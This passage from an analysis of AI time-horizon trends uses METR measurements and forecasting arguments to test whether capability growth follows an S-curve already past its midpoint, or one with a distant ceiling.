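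If the midpoint has supposedly passed, the ceiling can be at most twice the time horizon when the claim is made. Later models can refute the claim by exceeding that limit.

| If the midpoint had passed by the time of | Time horizon | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 10 hours |
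| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 24 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview's lower limit of 16 hours is above the first three ceilings, and the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is above all four. Even if Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 10.4 hours, the top of its interval, the third ceiling would be about 21 hours, still less than a work week. The fourth ceiling is less certain because the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. The later models' results therefore rule out an S-curve that was already past its midpoint in 2025, unless METR's estimates for the long tasks in TH2 are far too high.

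There are plausible reasons to expect a later slowdown. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimated after the release of TH1.1 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets, because a company can increase spending on one kind of training very quickly only while it is a small part of the total. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

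A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so METR's November figures did not show the predicted slowdown. But the figures would look much the same if growth had a distant ceiling. If the ceiling were 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, growth at a time horizon of 40 hours would be only 2% slower than at the start of the curve, which is far too little to detect. At 500 hours, growth would be 25% slower, and the doubling time would have risen to 4.8 months. The time horizon would take more than a year to grow from 40 hours to 500, and METR could detect the slowdown only with tasks that take people about three months.
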